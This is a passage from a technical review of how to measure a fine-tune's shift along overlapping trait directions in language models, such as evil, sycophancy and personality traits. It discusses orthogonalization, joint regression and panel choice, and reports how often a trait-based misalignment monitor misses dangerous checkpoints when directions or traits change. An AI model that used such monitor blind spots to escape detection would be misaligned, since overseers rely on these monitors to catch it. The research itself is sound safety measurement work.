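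Only two of the ten pairs in their matrix, extraversion with openness and agreeableness with neuroticism, have a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value. This selective rule may be a sensible compromise for steering, but it leaves large errors in a measurement. Neuroticism and extraversion have a cosine of −0.456, so the rule does not apply to them. If the extraversion direction stays unchanged, a shift of 10 units along the neuroticism direction still lowers the extraversion reading by 4.6.

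Part of the same group later tested the question more systematically in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026). They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B with the original directions and with five corrected sets. One set came from sequential orthogonalization and another from symmetric orthogonalization. A third came from a symmetric method meant to be milder, but in Llama it also made the directions fully perpendicular. The last two sets corrected only pairs whose cosine had an absolute value above 0.5, with one removing all of the overlap and the other removing half. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers to personality questions from 1 to 5 on each trait, and the researchers subtracted the ratings under negative steering from those under positive steering.

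The next table averages their results over the five traits. The side effect is the largest change, positive or negative, in any trait other than the one they steered.

| Model | Directions | Change in the steered trait | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | Half of large overlaps removed | 2.96 | 2.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | Symmetric | 3.14 | 2.86 |
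| Ministral 8B | Original | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Ministral 8B | Half of large overlaps removed | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| Ministral 8B | Symmetric | 2.34 | 2.24 |

Symmetric orthogonalization hardly changed the strength of steering and reduced the side effects only slightly, but the quality of the text fell. For extraversion in Llama, fluency under this nominally milder method dropped from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5 with positive steering and from 4.3 to 3.6 with negative steering. The uncorrected scores come from the group's earlier paper, so other differences between the experiments may account for some of this drop.

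The two papers seem to disagree about whether strict orthogonality weakens steering, which may be because they used different procedures. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim report how much of each original direction's signal remained in Llama. The figure ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 for the symmetric method and from −1.00 to 0.63 for the sequential method. A large drop would be unsurprising if the earlier paper used something closer to the sequential method, but it describes its procedure only as a subspace projection.

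The value of −1.00 may come from a sign flip in the software. Gram–Schmidt leaves the first direction unchanged, which should give exactly +1.00, and it never turns a later direction more than 90 degrees from its original. A value of −1.00 would mean that the direction is intact but reversed. Standard software for this calculation often flips signs, which makes no difference for most purposes but reverses the effect of steering. The behavioural results fit this explanation, since steering Llama towards conscientiousness and extraversion with the sequential directions moved both ratings about 3 points the wrong way. The paper instead attributes the poor result to order effects that destroy the meaning of the traits. Because a sign flip could also explain it, the experiment is weak evidence against sequential orthogonalization. The sign of every corrected direction should be checked before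 interpreting it.

The paper concludes that traits affect each other in behaviour even when no linear overlap remains between them. This is slightly overstated, because symmetric orthogonalization makes the new directions perpendicular to one another but leaves each one overlapping with the other traits' original directions. In the worked case, moving 10 units along the new evil direction still raises the reading on the original sycophancy direction by 3.2, compared with 6 before the correction. If the original direction produces sycophantic behaviour, some of the side effect should remain. A better test would steer along residual directions, which are perpendicular to all the other traits' original directions.

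Still, this leftover overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result. It is roughly half the original overlap, but the side effects fell by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. Part of the reduction may not show up on the rating scale, because differences of around 3 are close to the maximum of 4.

### Separating traits while learning the directions

Researchers can separate trait directions while deriving them, instead of correcting them afterward. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier for each personality trait to tell high from low examples, and uses its weights as the trait direction. The first classifier trains on ordinary activations. Each later classifier trains on a mix of ordinary activations and activations steered along the earlier traits' directions at random strengths. This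 makes movement along an earlier direction uninformative about the new trait, so the classifier learns to disregard it.

They tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time:

| Directions | Extraversion (target: up) | Neuroticism (target: up) | Agreeableness (target: down) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
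| Trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and a sharp rise usually means that the text is becoming incoherent. The directions trained in sequence moved all three traits much further and damaged the text less. They also had lower cosine similarities with one another than the separately trained directions did.

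This looks like the opposite of what the perpendicular personality directions did to fluency, but the tasks differ. Hoppe and colleagues steered several traits together, at different layers, and trained each later classifier on activations already changed by the earlier interventions. A correction based only on cosines lacks that information. As a measurement, however, the method has the same weakness as Gram–Schmidt, because the first trait keeps everything it shares with the others. The comparison above does not include a different training order.

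A penalty on overlap removes the need for an order. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with image models, in which directions for "beard" and "necktie" overlap because the two often appear in the same photographs. They learn all the directions together by minimising

L = L(fit) + λ ‖G − I‖²

where L(fit) measures how badly the directions represent their own concepts. The second term is the sum of the squared differences between the Gram matrix and the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is zero only when all the directions are perpendicular, and λ determines how much this matters relative to the fit.

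The researchers tried values of λ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on 40 concepts in photographs of celebrities. They checked whether a direction still represented its concept by measuring how reliably it ranked images with the concept above images without it. With λ between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular and ranked images slightly better on average than before. At larger values, the ranking became much worse because the penalty outweighed the fit. In the extreme, the procedure can return any set of perpendicular directions, even ones unrelated to the concepts.

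The averages also hid differences between concepts. When the researchers applied the penalty to directions they had already trained, "pale skin" became easier to recognise and "young" became harder. Their method allows a heavier penalty for chosen pairs, which is a gradual version of the 0.5 threshold. For trait directions in language models, zeros off the diagonal of the Gram matrix are no evidence of a good correction, so it is also necessary to check that each direction still identifies its trait.

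### What a trait means without the others

Psychologists have argued for years about a similar correction called partialling, in which they often use regression to remove from one measure whatever it shares with another. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, take their examples from research on aggression and psychopathy. They think the most important danger is that it becomes difficult to know what a variable represents once the variance it shares with the others is removed. Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues, in *The questionable practice of partialing to refine scores*, apply the criticism to psychological measures in general. The two papers have two authors in common, so they should not count as independent support.

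There are still good reasons to separate traits. Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2014) point out that the two main dimensions of psychopathy can relate to other things in opposite ways. The first, covering emotional and interpersonal deficits, goes with less proneness to depression, and the second, covering an antisocial and impulsive lifestyle, goes with more. A single psychopathy score would blur this difference. This is a reason to measure the two dimensions separately, but it does not establish what either one means after a researcher has subtracted the other from it.

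For trait directions, the problem is easiest to see with evil and deception. Suppose that the evil direction combines cruelty and deception, as the definition in *Steering at the Source* suggests, and that cruelty and deception are themselves perpendicular:

v(evil) = 0.8 v(cruelty) + 0.6 v(deception)

The cosine between evil and deception is then 0.6. Now let fine-tuning make a model 10 units crueller and leave its honesty exactly as it was. The raw projections are 8 for evil and 0 for deception. The partial projections are

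evil: (8 − 0.6 × 0) / 0.8 = 10

deception: (0 − 0.6 × 8) / 0.8 = −6

The evil result makes sense, because evil without deception is cruelty and the model became 10 units crueller. The deception result means that the model is less deceptive than one would expect from its rise in evil. It is badly misleading in a column headed "deception", because most readers would conclude that the model became much more honest.

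The arithmetic is the same as in the extraversion example, where the correction revealed a change that the raw reading had missed, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether −6 reflects a real change here. If "evil" is a single thing in the model that always brings deception with it, the change is real, because something else must have pushed the model back towards honesty. But there was no such push if "evil" is merely a name for cruelty and deception together. The objection of Lynam and colleagues has most force here, because the interpretation depends on what the traits are.

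When one trait is a component of another, the component should come first in the orthogonalization order. Sequential orthogonalization with deception first gives 0 for deception and 10 for the rest of evil, which is what happened to the model. The second number measures evil beyond deception, so labeling it "evil" would be inaccurate.

The objection is much weaker for concepts that clearly exist apart from each other. In one experiment, Erogullari and colleagues added timestamps and white boxes to photographs, so that boxes appeared in half of the images with a timestamp and in a tenth of those without. An image classifier had learned to use the timestamp as a clue to hair colour. Suppressing the original timestamp direction lowered accuracy on clean photographs because it also damaged features that the classifier needed. Using the perpendicular direction, they could suppress the timestamp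 with little of this damage. The meaning of "timestamp without box" is clear because thousands of photographs show one. It is an empirical question whether a language model contains anything that corresponds to sycophancy without warmth, or evil without deception.

Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that is kind to users without simply agreeing with them. They had other models write 1,000 sets of five answers, ranging from very cold to very warm, with instructions to keep the facts and the degree of agreement the same within each set. In 503 of the sets, the user held a belief that the answers were supposed to contradict. GPT-6 Astra reviewed these sets and found no answer, however warm, that endorsed the belief. The researchers derived the warmth direction from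 the coldest and warmest answers.

They then gave the model pairs of answers and counted how often it preferred the warm or the sycophantic one:

| Steering | Sycophantic answers preferred | Warm answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, corrected method | 51.5% | 43.0% |

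The corrected method converts each activation into separate coordinates for warmth and sycophancy, sets the coordinates to the desired values and converts the result back. Warmth was 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary steering, and sycophancy was no higher. But the model was still much less warm than it was without steering.

Ogasawara and colleagues also plotted the activations of their examples on the two traits. Even after the correction, almost none fell in the warm, non-sycophantic region. They suspect that some examples inherently express both traits, although the instructions were meant to vary only one. A researcher can always calculate a direction for warmth without sycophancy and measure activations along it, but with so few examples in that region, there is little evidence of how the model would behave if its activations moved there.

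## Joint regression on many trait directions

Joint regression leaves the trait directions as they are, overlaps included, and fits the activation shift as a weighted sum of all of them at once. A few directions can rarely reproduce a movement through thousands of dimensions exactly. The usual solution is least squares, which means choosing the weights that leave the shortest remainder, or in other words minimising

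‖Δ − β₁v₁ − β₂v₂ − … − βₙvₙ‖²

At the minimum, the remainder is perpendicular to every direction in the panel. If it still had a component along one of them, changing that trait's weight would shorten it. Setting the dot product of the remainder with each vᵢ to zero gives p = Gβ, the equation that earlier linked readings to movements. Its solution is

β = G⁻¹p

In the worked case, with readings of 10 and 8 and a cosine of 0.6, the coefficients are

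β(evil) = (10 − 0.6 × 8) / (1 − 0.6²) = 5.2 / 0.64 = 8.125

β(sycophancy) = (8 − 0.6 × 10) / (1 − 0.6²) = 2 / 0.64 = 3.125

The evil coefficient is also the dot product of the shift with a single vector, 1.5625 v(evil) − 0.9375 v(sycophancy). This dot product increases by 1 for each unit of movement along the evil direction and does not change with movement along the sycophancy direction. The vector lies 37 degrees from the evil direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a concept's pattern, the direction along which it moves the activations, and its filter, the direction that best detects it. The two directions differ because the filter has to cancel interference from other concepts. Steering a model towards evil should therefore use the original direction, with the filter kept for measurement.

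Standard regression software can run this fit, but its standard errors are meaningless because it treats the 3,584 coordinates of a Qwen activation as independent observations. This makes the coefficients look extremely precise. Their uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, the training run and the directions.

### Coefficients and partial projections

Partial projections follow directly from the coefficients. The residual direction qᵢ is perpendicular to every other trait in the panel and to the remainder. When we take the dot product of qᵢ with the fitted sum, only trait i's own term survives:

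tᵢ = βᵢ (vᵢ · qᵢ) = βᵢ / √((G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

For two traits with a cosine of 0.6, the square root is 1.25. Dividing the coefficients of 8.125 and 3.125 by it gives the partial projections of 6.5 and 2.5 from the previous section. The square root is always positive, so the two methods agree on whether each trait rose, fell or stayed the same.

Coefficients and partial projections can give different answers about which trait moved most, because the square root that converts a coefficient into a partial projection differs between traits. In the panel of five personality directions, it is 0.65 for openness and 0.83 for conscientiousness. Coefficients of 5 for openness and 4.5 for conscientiousness would become partial projections of about 3.3 and 3.7, which reverses the order.

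The coefficients are the amounts of each direction in the panel that together best approximate the measured shift. If the error in that shift is equally large in every direction, all partial projections have the same error, whereas coefficients have larger errors for traits that overlap strongly with others. Partial projections are therefore better for judging which changes stand out from the noise.

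Neither method determines what a trait means once the others are held fixed. In the earlier example of a model that became 10 units crueller and no less honest, the partial projections were 10 for evil and −6 for deception. Joint regression gives coefficients of 12.5 and −7.5, which makes the apparent gain in honesty even larger.

### Dividing up the explained shift

The squared length of the fitted sum is the dot product of the readings and the coefficients. In the worked case it is 10 × 8.125 + 8 × 3.125 = 106.25. Removing evil from the panel would lower the total by 42.25, the square of its partial projection, and removing sycophancy would lower it by 6.25. These are the traits' unique portions, and the other 57.75 is shared because either trait can account for it without the other.

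Readers usually want the explained total divided between the traits, and there are several reasonable ways to do this. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed one of them for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. It adds the traits to the panel in every possible order and averages how much each one adds to the explained total. Evil adds 100 when it comes first and 42.25 when it comes second, an average of 71.1. Sycophancy adds 64 when it comes first and 6.25 when it comes second, an average of 35.1.

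| Rule | Evil | Sycophancy | Evil's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil first | 100 | 6.25 | 94% |
| Reading times coefficient | 81.25 | 25 | 76% |
| Squared symmetric readings | 75.6 | 30.6 | 71% |
| Shapley | 71.1 | 35.1 | 67% |
| Sycophancy first | 42.25 | 64 | 40% |

With two traits, the Shapley rule splits the shared portion in half. This treats the traits alike, but the split is a convention that corresponds to nothing in the model's activations. Readers of a report that gives only the Shapley values can't tell that more than half of the explained amount is ambiguous.

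The shared portion can be negative, so a pie chart can't always show how the explained shift divides. In the example where movement along neuroticism cancelled the reading for extraversion, the unique portions are 79.2 and 16.5, but the two traits together explain only 79.2. The shared portion is therefore −16.5, because the two movements partly offset each other.

A related limit applies to rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their contributions to a prediction can reflect the individual model, survive retraining and rank every feature all at once. In the paper's example of a credit model, changing only the random seed can switch whether a borrower's income or debt-to-income ratio ranks as the most important factor. The paper recommends averaging over at least 25 retrained models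 and reporting a tie between features that the average cannot separate. The theorem doesn't cover a single regression on fixed directions, which gives one definite answer, but it becomes relevant when a researcher compares results across training runs or prompt sets. In those comparisons, a tie between traits such as evil and sycophancy is a legitimate finding.

### The unexplained remainder

These numbers describe only the part of the shift that the panel can reproduce. Suppose the whole shift in the worked case has a length of 40. Its squared length is 1,600, and evil and sycophancy together explain 106.25 of that, or 6.6%. The unexplained part has a length of about 38.7, nearly four times that of the explained part.

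The coefficients can be correct even though the two directions explain only 6.6% of the shift. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two directions would explain about 2/3,584, or 0.06%, of a shift in a random direction, so 6.6% is more than a hundred times the share expected by chance. Activations vary much more along some axes than others, though, so a fairer baseline would use random directions with the same covariance as ordinary activations. Still, "fine-tuning made the model more evil" would describe only a small part of what the training did.

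Researchers should report the explained share next to the coefficients, and they need the full shift to calculate it. A team that stores only the trait readings can still compute β later, but it can't tell whether the panel explained 6% of the shift or 60%.

### When two directions nearly coincide

If two directions have a cosine of 0.95 and readings of 10 and 9.5, the regression gives them coefficients of 10 and 0. If the second reading were 10 instead, both coefficients would be 5.1. A 5% difference in one reading, well within what a new set of prompts could cause, therefore changes the result from one trait having moved to both having moved.

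The reason is clearest from the sum and the difference of the coefficients. For two traits with cosine c,

β₁ + β₂ = (p₁ + p₂) / (1 + c)

β₁ − β₂ = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 − c)

With c = 0.95, the second equation multiplies any difference between the readings by 20, including any errors. The first equation divides by 1.95, so the sum hardly changes, from 10 in the first case to 10.3 in the second. The data determine how far the model moved along what the two traits have in common, but barely determine how that movement splits between them.

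Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor:

(G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ = 1 / (1 − Rᵢ²)

Here Rᵢ² is the share of direction i's squared length that the other directions in the panel can reproduce. The factor is the variance of a trait's coefficient relative to what it would be if the trait were perpendicular to the rest. For two directions, it is 1.56 at a cosine of 0.6 and 10.3 at a cosine of 0.95, where errors are about three times as large as they would be for perpendicular directions. For the five personality directions that Bhandari and colleagues measured, the factor lies between about 1.5 and 2.4. In the Gemma model of Nghiem and colleagues, the two most strongly overlapping traits each have a factor of at least 1.8, because their overlap with each other alone gives that value and adding more directions cannot lower it. Joint regression is still usable on these panels, though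 its estimates are less precise.

Bhandari and colleagues also ran principal component analysis on their five directions to find the axes along which the directions vary most. In every model, three axes explained more than 90% of the variance. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems if they subtracted the mean first, as standard software does. Five vectors then have at most four axes of variation, and the largest three must explain at least 75% of the variance.

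### Ridge and sparse fits

Ridge regression reduces the instability by penalising large coefficients. It adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the quantity that least squares minimises, and the solution becomes

β = (G + λI)⁻¹p

For the two directions with a cosine of 0.95, different penalties give these coefficients:

| λ | Readings 10 and 9.5 | Readings 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 and 0.0 | 5.1 and 5.1 |
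| 0.01 | 9.1 and 0.8 | 5.1 and 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 and 3.1 | 4.9 and 4.9 |
| 1 | 3.5 and 3.1 | 3.4 and 3.4 |

With λ = 0.1, the change in the second reading moves the coefficients much less than before. The penalty that stabilizes the coefficients also biases them. If only the first trait had changed, the correct coefficients would be 10 and 0, but ridge regression would give 6.4 and 3.1.

As λ grows, the Gram matrix matters less, and the coefficients become proportional to the raw projections. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes the same limit for probes, which are models trained to read a concept from activations. With a very large penalty, a ridge probe reduces to the covariance between activations and concept. For trait panels, raw projection and joint regression are therefore the two ends of one scale, and λ sets how much of the overlap correction to apply.

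*Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025), a physics paper that also deals with correlated inputs, recommends plotting every weight against the penalty λ to decide how large λ should be. Weights that stabilize before the penalty dominates the fit are more trustworthy than those that keep changing or switch sign. For a trait panel, the plot takes seconds and is more informative than the weights at any single value of λ.

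The lasso is a popular alternative that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which often sets some of them to exactly zero. The result is easy to read because only a few traits keep nonzero coefficients, but when directions overlap, they can be the wrong traits. With a cosine of 0.95 again, minimising half the squared remainder plus 2 times the sum of the absolute coefficients turns readings of 10 and 9.6 into coefficients of 8 and 0. Swapping the two readings swaps the coefficients. Caraker and colleagues similarly conclude that the lasso favours one of a set of correlated features and gives the rest coefficients of zero.

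Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness on a larger scale. These networks break activations down into thousands of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when feature directions are highly correlated, a penalty on absolute values strong enough to suppress spurious features also shrinks the real ones by about 25%. Adding a ridge penalty stabilised training but activated more than 200 features at once, compared with about 22 without it. These numbers don't carry over to a panel of seven traits, which is a much easier problem, but there is no reason to expect a sparse penalty to resolve overlap by itself.

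Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy search that selects directions one at a time. It starts with the direction that has the largest reading and fits its weight. It then adds the direction that has the largest dot product with the remainder and refits all the weights together. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes this as repeatedly looking for the concept that best accounts for what the current explanation misses. In the worked case, the search picks evil first, with a weight of 10, which accounts for 100 of the 106.25. If the search stops there, the report omits sycophancy, but if it continues, the joint refit gives weights of 8.125 for evil and 3.125 for sycophancy.

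*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses the same algorithm to reduce a direction's overlap with other concepts before measuring anything. It fits the target concept's embedding with the most similar distractor concepts and keeps the remainder, which is perpendicular to every distractor it selected. The method leaves the smaller overlaps in place, so it changes the original direction less than a full partial projection does.

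### Weighting the fit by covariance

Whitening adjusts cosines for the fact that activations vary more along some axes than along others, and generalized least squares makes the same adjustment in the fit. With the trait directions as the rows of V, and Σ as the covariance of the movements that have nothing to do with the traits, the coefficients are

β = (V Σ⁻¹ Vᵀ)⁻¹ V Σ⁻¹ Δ

As with whitening, the coefficients change only if there is a remainder, but a large remainder can change them a great deal. For example, if ordinary activations tend to move 0.1 units along the midpoint between evil and sycophancy for every unit along the direction of the remainder, then the shift of length 40, with its remainder of 38.7 units, would be expected to move about 3.9 units along the midpoint. Generalized least squares removes this expected movement, which lowers the evil and sycophancy coefficients from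 8.1 and 3.1 to about 6.0 and 1.0, so most of the measured sycophancy is a side effect of the larger movement along the remainder.

The difficulty is choosing and estimating Σ. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the covariance of the vectors with which a model scores possible output tokens, so that unrelated concepts are roughly perpendicular. For a fine-tuning shift, a researcher might prefer the covariance across prompts or across harmless fine-tunes, and each choice gives different coefficients. None is easy to estimate. For example, activations on 115 prompts vary along at most 114 axes, so their covariance matrix has no inverse in 3,584 dimensions.

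With more prompts the inverse exists, but it puts very large weights on the axes with the least variance, where sampling noise can easily be mistaken for signal. *Pretty Linear Liars* analyses this problem for probes trained without a penalty, where a direction unrelated to the concept can dominate the probe because it has very little variance. The standard fix is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ. This moves the result back towards ordinary least squares, so the more complicated method offers little benefit without plenty of activation data.

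### Trait directions are estimates

The calculations so far treat the Gram matrix as exact, but each direction used to compute it is estimated from a limited set of prompts. When Nghiem and colleagues recomputed their directions, the average cosine with the originals was 0.94 using fewer prompts and 0.88 using paraphrases. The lowest cosine with fewer prompts was 0.68, for power-seeking in Llama. The 0.94 average somewhat overstates how stable the directions are, because every subset reused three of the five original prompts per pole.

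Even a cosine of 0.94 allows a turn of 20 degrees, and the effect on the coefficients depends on which way the direction turns. The next table turns the evil direction in the worked case by 20 degrees, with everything else unchanged. The third row assumes that the remainder has no component along the turn.

| Evil direction | Cosine with sycophancy | Evil coefficient | Sycophancy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
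| Original | 0.60 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Turned directly away from sycophancy | 0.29 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Turned at right angles to both | 0.56 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Turned directly towards sycophancy | 0.84 | 11.9 | −1.9 |

Random errors in a high-dimensional space are mostly at right angles to everything else, so the third row is the typical case if the errors are random. Such errors transfer some of the change from the noisier trait to the cleaner one. But errors from prompt wording are not random. If someone rewrites the evil prompts so that the villain also flatters people, the evil direction turns towards sycophancy, and the model's sycophancy coefficient changes sign.

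New prompts matter less for detection than for regression coefficients, which depend on the exact angles between directions. Nghiem and colleagues found that their misalignment monitor, which uses raw readings, ranked checkpoints almost as well with the paraphrased directions. At the old threshold, the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, but recalibrating the monitor recovered part of the loss.

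Changing the extraction method changes a trait direction far more than changing the wording does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived each persona direction in three ways, from descriptions, dialogues and narratives. In both OLMo-3 and Apertus-8B, the directions for the same trait had cosines below 0.5. Nghiem and colleagues found more overlap than that between some different traits. Yet each version could steer Apertus on all three kinds of prompt, so none is simply wrong. A coefficient for "evil" therefore describes evil as a particular method elicits it, and all the directions in a panel should come from the same method.

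The practical way to estimate the uncertainty in each coefficient is to repeat the whole calculation a thousand times. In each round, a researcher redraws the extraction prompts at random, rebuilds every direction and the Gram matrix, redraws the measurement prompts, and solves for β again. The middle 95% of a coefficient's values gives a usable interval for it. When traits share questions, as they do in the protocol of Nghiem and colleagues, their errors are correlated, so it is important to redraw them together.

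Resampling prompts does not account for the randomness of training. Two fine-tunes on the same data with different seeds will produce somewhat different shifts, and measuring how much they differ requires additional runs. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), a study of steering along three overlapping empathy directions, measures its sources of uncertainty separately. It resamples the 200 test items to get intervals, repeats the extraction with three seeds, and separately varies the seed for text generation. Every steering effect kept the same sign throughout. Reporting the sources separately helps researchers decide whether to add test items, extraction prompts or training runs.

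### Traits missing from the panel

Resampling cannot reveal a direction that the researcher left out of the panel. Suppose a fine-tune moves a model 10 units along an unlisted direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with both evil and sycophancy, and along no other direction. Both readings are 5, and the joint regression gives each trait a coefficient of 5 / 1.6 = 3.125, even though neither trait moved. If the researcher adds the missing direction to the panel, its coefficient is 10 and the other two fall to 0.

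The original readings of 10 for evil and 8 for sycophancy could also have come from a movement of 5 units along evil and 10 along the unlisted direction, which gives 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8. The sycophancy coefficient of 3.125 is correct if the panel is complete, but its true value is zero if the model moved this way. The two explanations differ only in the remainder, which includes 8.3 units of the unlisted movement in the second case.

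The same thing can happen with measured overlaps. Suppose a model moves 10 units along openness, one of the five personality directions, and the regression includes only the other four. The coefficients are 6.4 for extraversion, 2.7 for conscientiousness, 1.2 for agreeableness and −0.1 for neuroticism. Together, these four traits explain 57% of the squared shift, even though none of them changed.

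Style and topic are obvious candidates for omitted directions because nearly every fine-tune changes them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how much they overlap with persona in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf had the model process identical responses, once after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a cautious one, and extracted the main axes of the difference. He did the same for style and topic contrasts. The persona axes shared 18.2% of their squared length with the style axes and 9.7% with the topic axes, compared with about 0.16% expected by chance.

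Nadaf correctly emphasises that persona is mostly separate from style, since 82% lies outside the overlap. For measuring a shift, though, the relevant figure is the square root of 0.182, because a movement along a typical style direction would have a persona component about 43% as long as the movement itself. That is close to the cosine of 0.5 in the invented example. The evidence comes from a single model, and other persona directions could overlap less.

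Sentiment is another candidate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model on cheerful customer-service dialogues might therefore lower its harmlessness reading through the tone of the dialogues alone. Perhaps the most important candidate is a change common to all fine-tuning. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, one shared axis accounted for about half the length of the shift in each of 24 fine-tunes.

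Researchers can add control directions for style, length, topic and sentiment to the panel, even if they don't need the coefficients for those directions. Each addition removes one possible source of error but raises the variance inflation of any trait it overlaps with. A control that nearly duplicates a trait will absorb the change it was supposed to isolate. It therefore helps to report the trait coefficients with and without each control, and to say which conclusions depend on it.

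### Large panels

Including more trait directions in a regression can reduce the errors caused by omitting some, but it makes the coefficients hard to interpret when the directions overlap heavily. The 385 trait directions of Geng and colleagues cover most words for human character, and two axes dominate them, so many of the directions nearly repeat one another. A regression on all 385 would have a solution, but it would spread one change across dozens of near-synonyms, with large positive and negative coefficients that mostly cancel.

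The explained share also becomes less meaningful as the panel grows. A panel of 385 directions in 3,584 dimensions would explain about 10.7% of a random shift, more than the 6.6% that two traits explained in the worked case. With 3,584 independent directions, the panel would fit any shift perfectly. The share explained by a large panel therefore needs a comparison with the share explained by equally large panels of random directions.

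*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) measures 171 emotion directions before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It measures each emotion separately and does not correct for overlap. The ten emotions whose readings fell most include regretful, remorseful, guilty, sorry and self-critical, along with nostalgic, reflective and sentimental. The paper sorts most of them into a guilt-related group and a wistful one. This is probably the right level of detail, because the finding may amount to two changes, or even one. A regression that divided the fall between "remorseful" and "regretful" would be fitting noise.

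For large panels, a researcher can combine near-synonyms into groups before the regression, or replace the directions with a few main axes. In the data of Geng and colleagues, the two largest axes correspond roughly to intellectual competence and social warmth. Both approaches keep the well-determined sums and discard the poorly determined differences. The labels become vaguer, and a rare but important trait such as deception can disappear into a broad axis.

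A small panel of traits can be enough when the goal is only to raise an alarm. With just honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, the monitor of Nghiem and colleagues missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints, the same number as with all seven traits. When power-seeking and helpfulness replaced honesty and corrigibility, it missed 63, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. Which traits were in the panel evidently mattered more than how many. But the original three traits were much less adequate for describing the change than for raising the alarm. The main axis of movement calculated from them had a cosine of only 0.70 with the axis calculated from all seven.

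### Traits that are mixtures of other traits

Joint regression requires that no direction in the panel be a linear combination of the others. In the earlier example, evil is 0.8 of cruelty plus 0.6 of deception. If all three are in the panel, a shift of 10 units along evil can also be described as 8 along cruelty and 6 along deception, or as 5 along evil, 4 along cruelty and 3 along deception, and all of these fit perfectly. The Gram matrix then has no inverse, and software that avoids the error usually returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is 5, 4 and 3. A greedy search would return 10 for evil and nothing else. The researcher has to choose between keeping the compound trait and keeping its components.

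Sycophancy may be a compound of other traits. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* proposes building it from the six traits of the HEXACO personality model: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Each has four narrower subtraits. One proposed mixture adds flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness, which should produce a model that agrees with people to avoid conflict. Another adds social self-esteem and patience and subtracts modesty, which should produce a model that flatters people to improve its own standing.

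The paper has not yet tested these mixtures. Its preliminary cosines, computed from 200 pairs of contrasting texts per trait, fit the proposed mixtures only loosely. Sycophancy had little or no correlation with openness or emotionality, although subtraits of both appear in the mixtures. This does not refute the mixtures, because subtraits could cancel out within a broad trait. The notable correlation with honesty-humility is harder to explain. The paper suggests that modesty may increase sycophancy, but one of its mixtures subtracts modesty, and the personality inventory describes people who score low on honesty-humility as flattering others to get what they want.

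Cosines with single traits can't show whether sycophancy is a mixture, because the HEXACO directions may overlap among themselves. A better test is to run the joint regression on the sycophancy direction itself. If g is the list of its cosines with the six traits and G is their Gram matrix, then

R² = gᵀG⁻¹g

is the share of its squared length that they can reproduce. With R² close to 1, sycophancy would be redundant and should leave the panel, or the six traits should. With R² at 0.3, say, 70% of it would be something that the personality traits do not capture, and its variance inflation factor would be a harmless 1.4.

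Even an R² of 1 would not show which traits are basic. If sycophancy is a mixture of extraversion and other traits, extraversion is equally a mixture of sycophancy and the rest, and there is no geometric reason to prefer one description. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves a related point about learned steering vectors. When a method recovers concepts only up to a linear mixture, each vector may change every concept, and undoing the mixture requires pairs of examples that differ in one concept at a time. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to collect such pairs for two traits, using answer sets that varied warmth while keeping the degree of agreement fixed, but a panel of seven traits would need pairs for every trait.

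## What correction changes in measured fine-tunes

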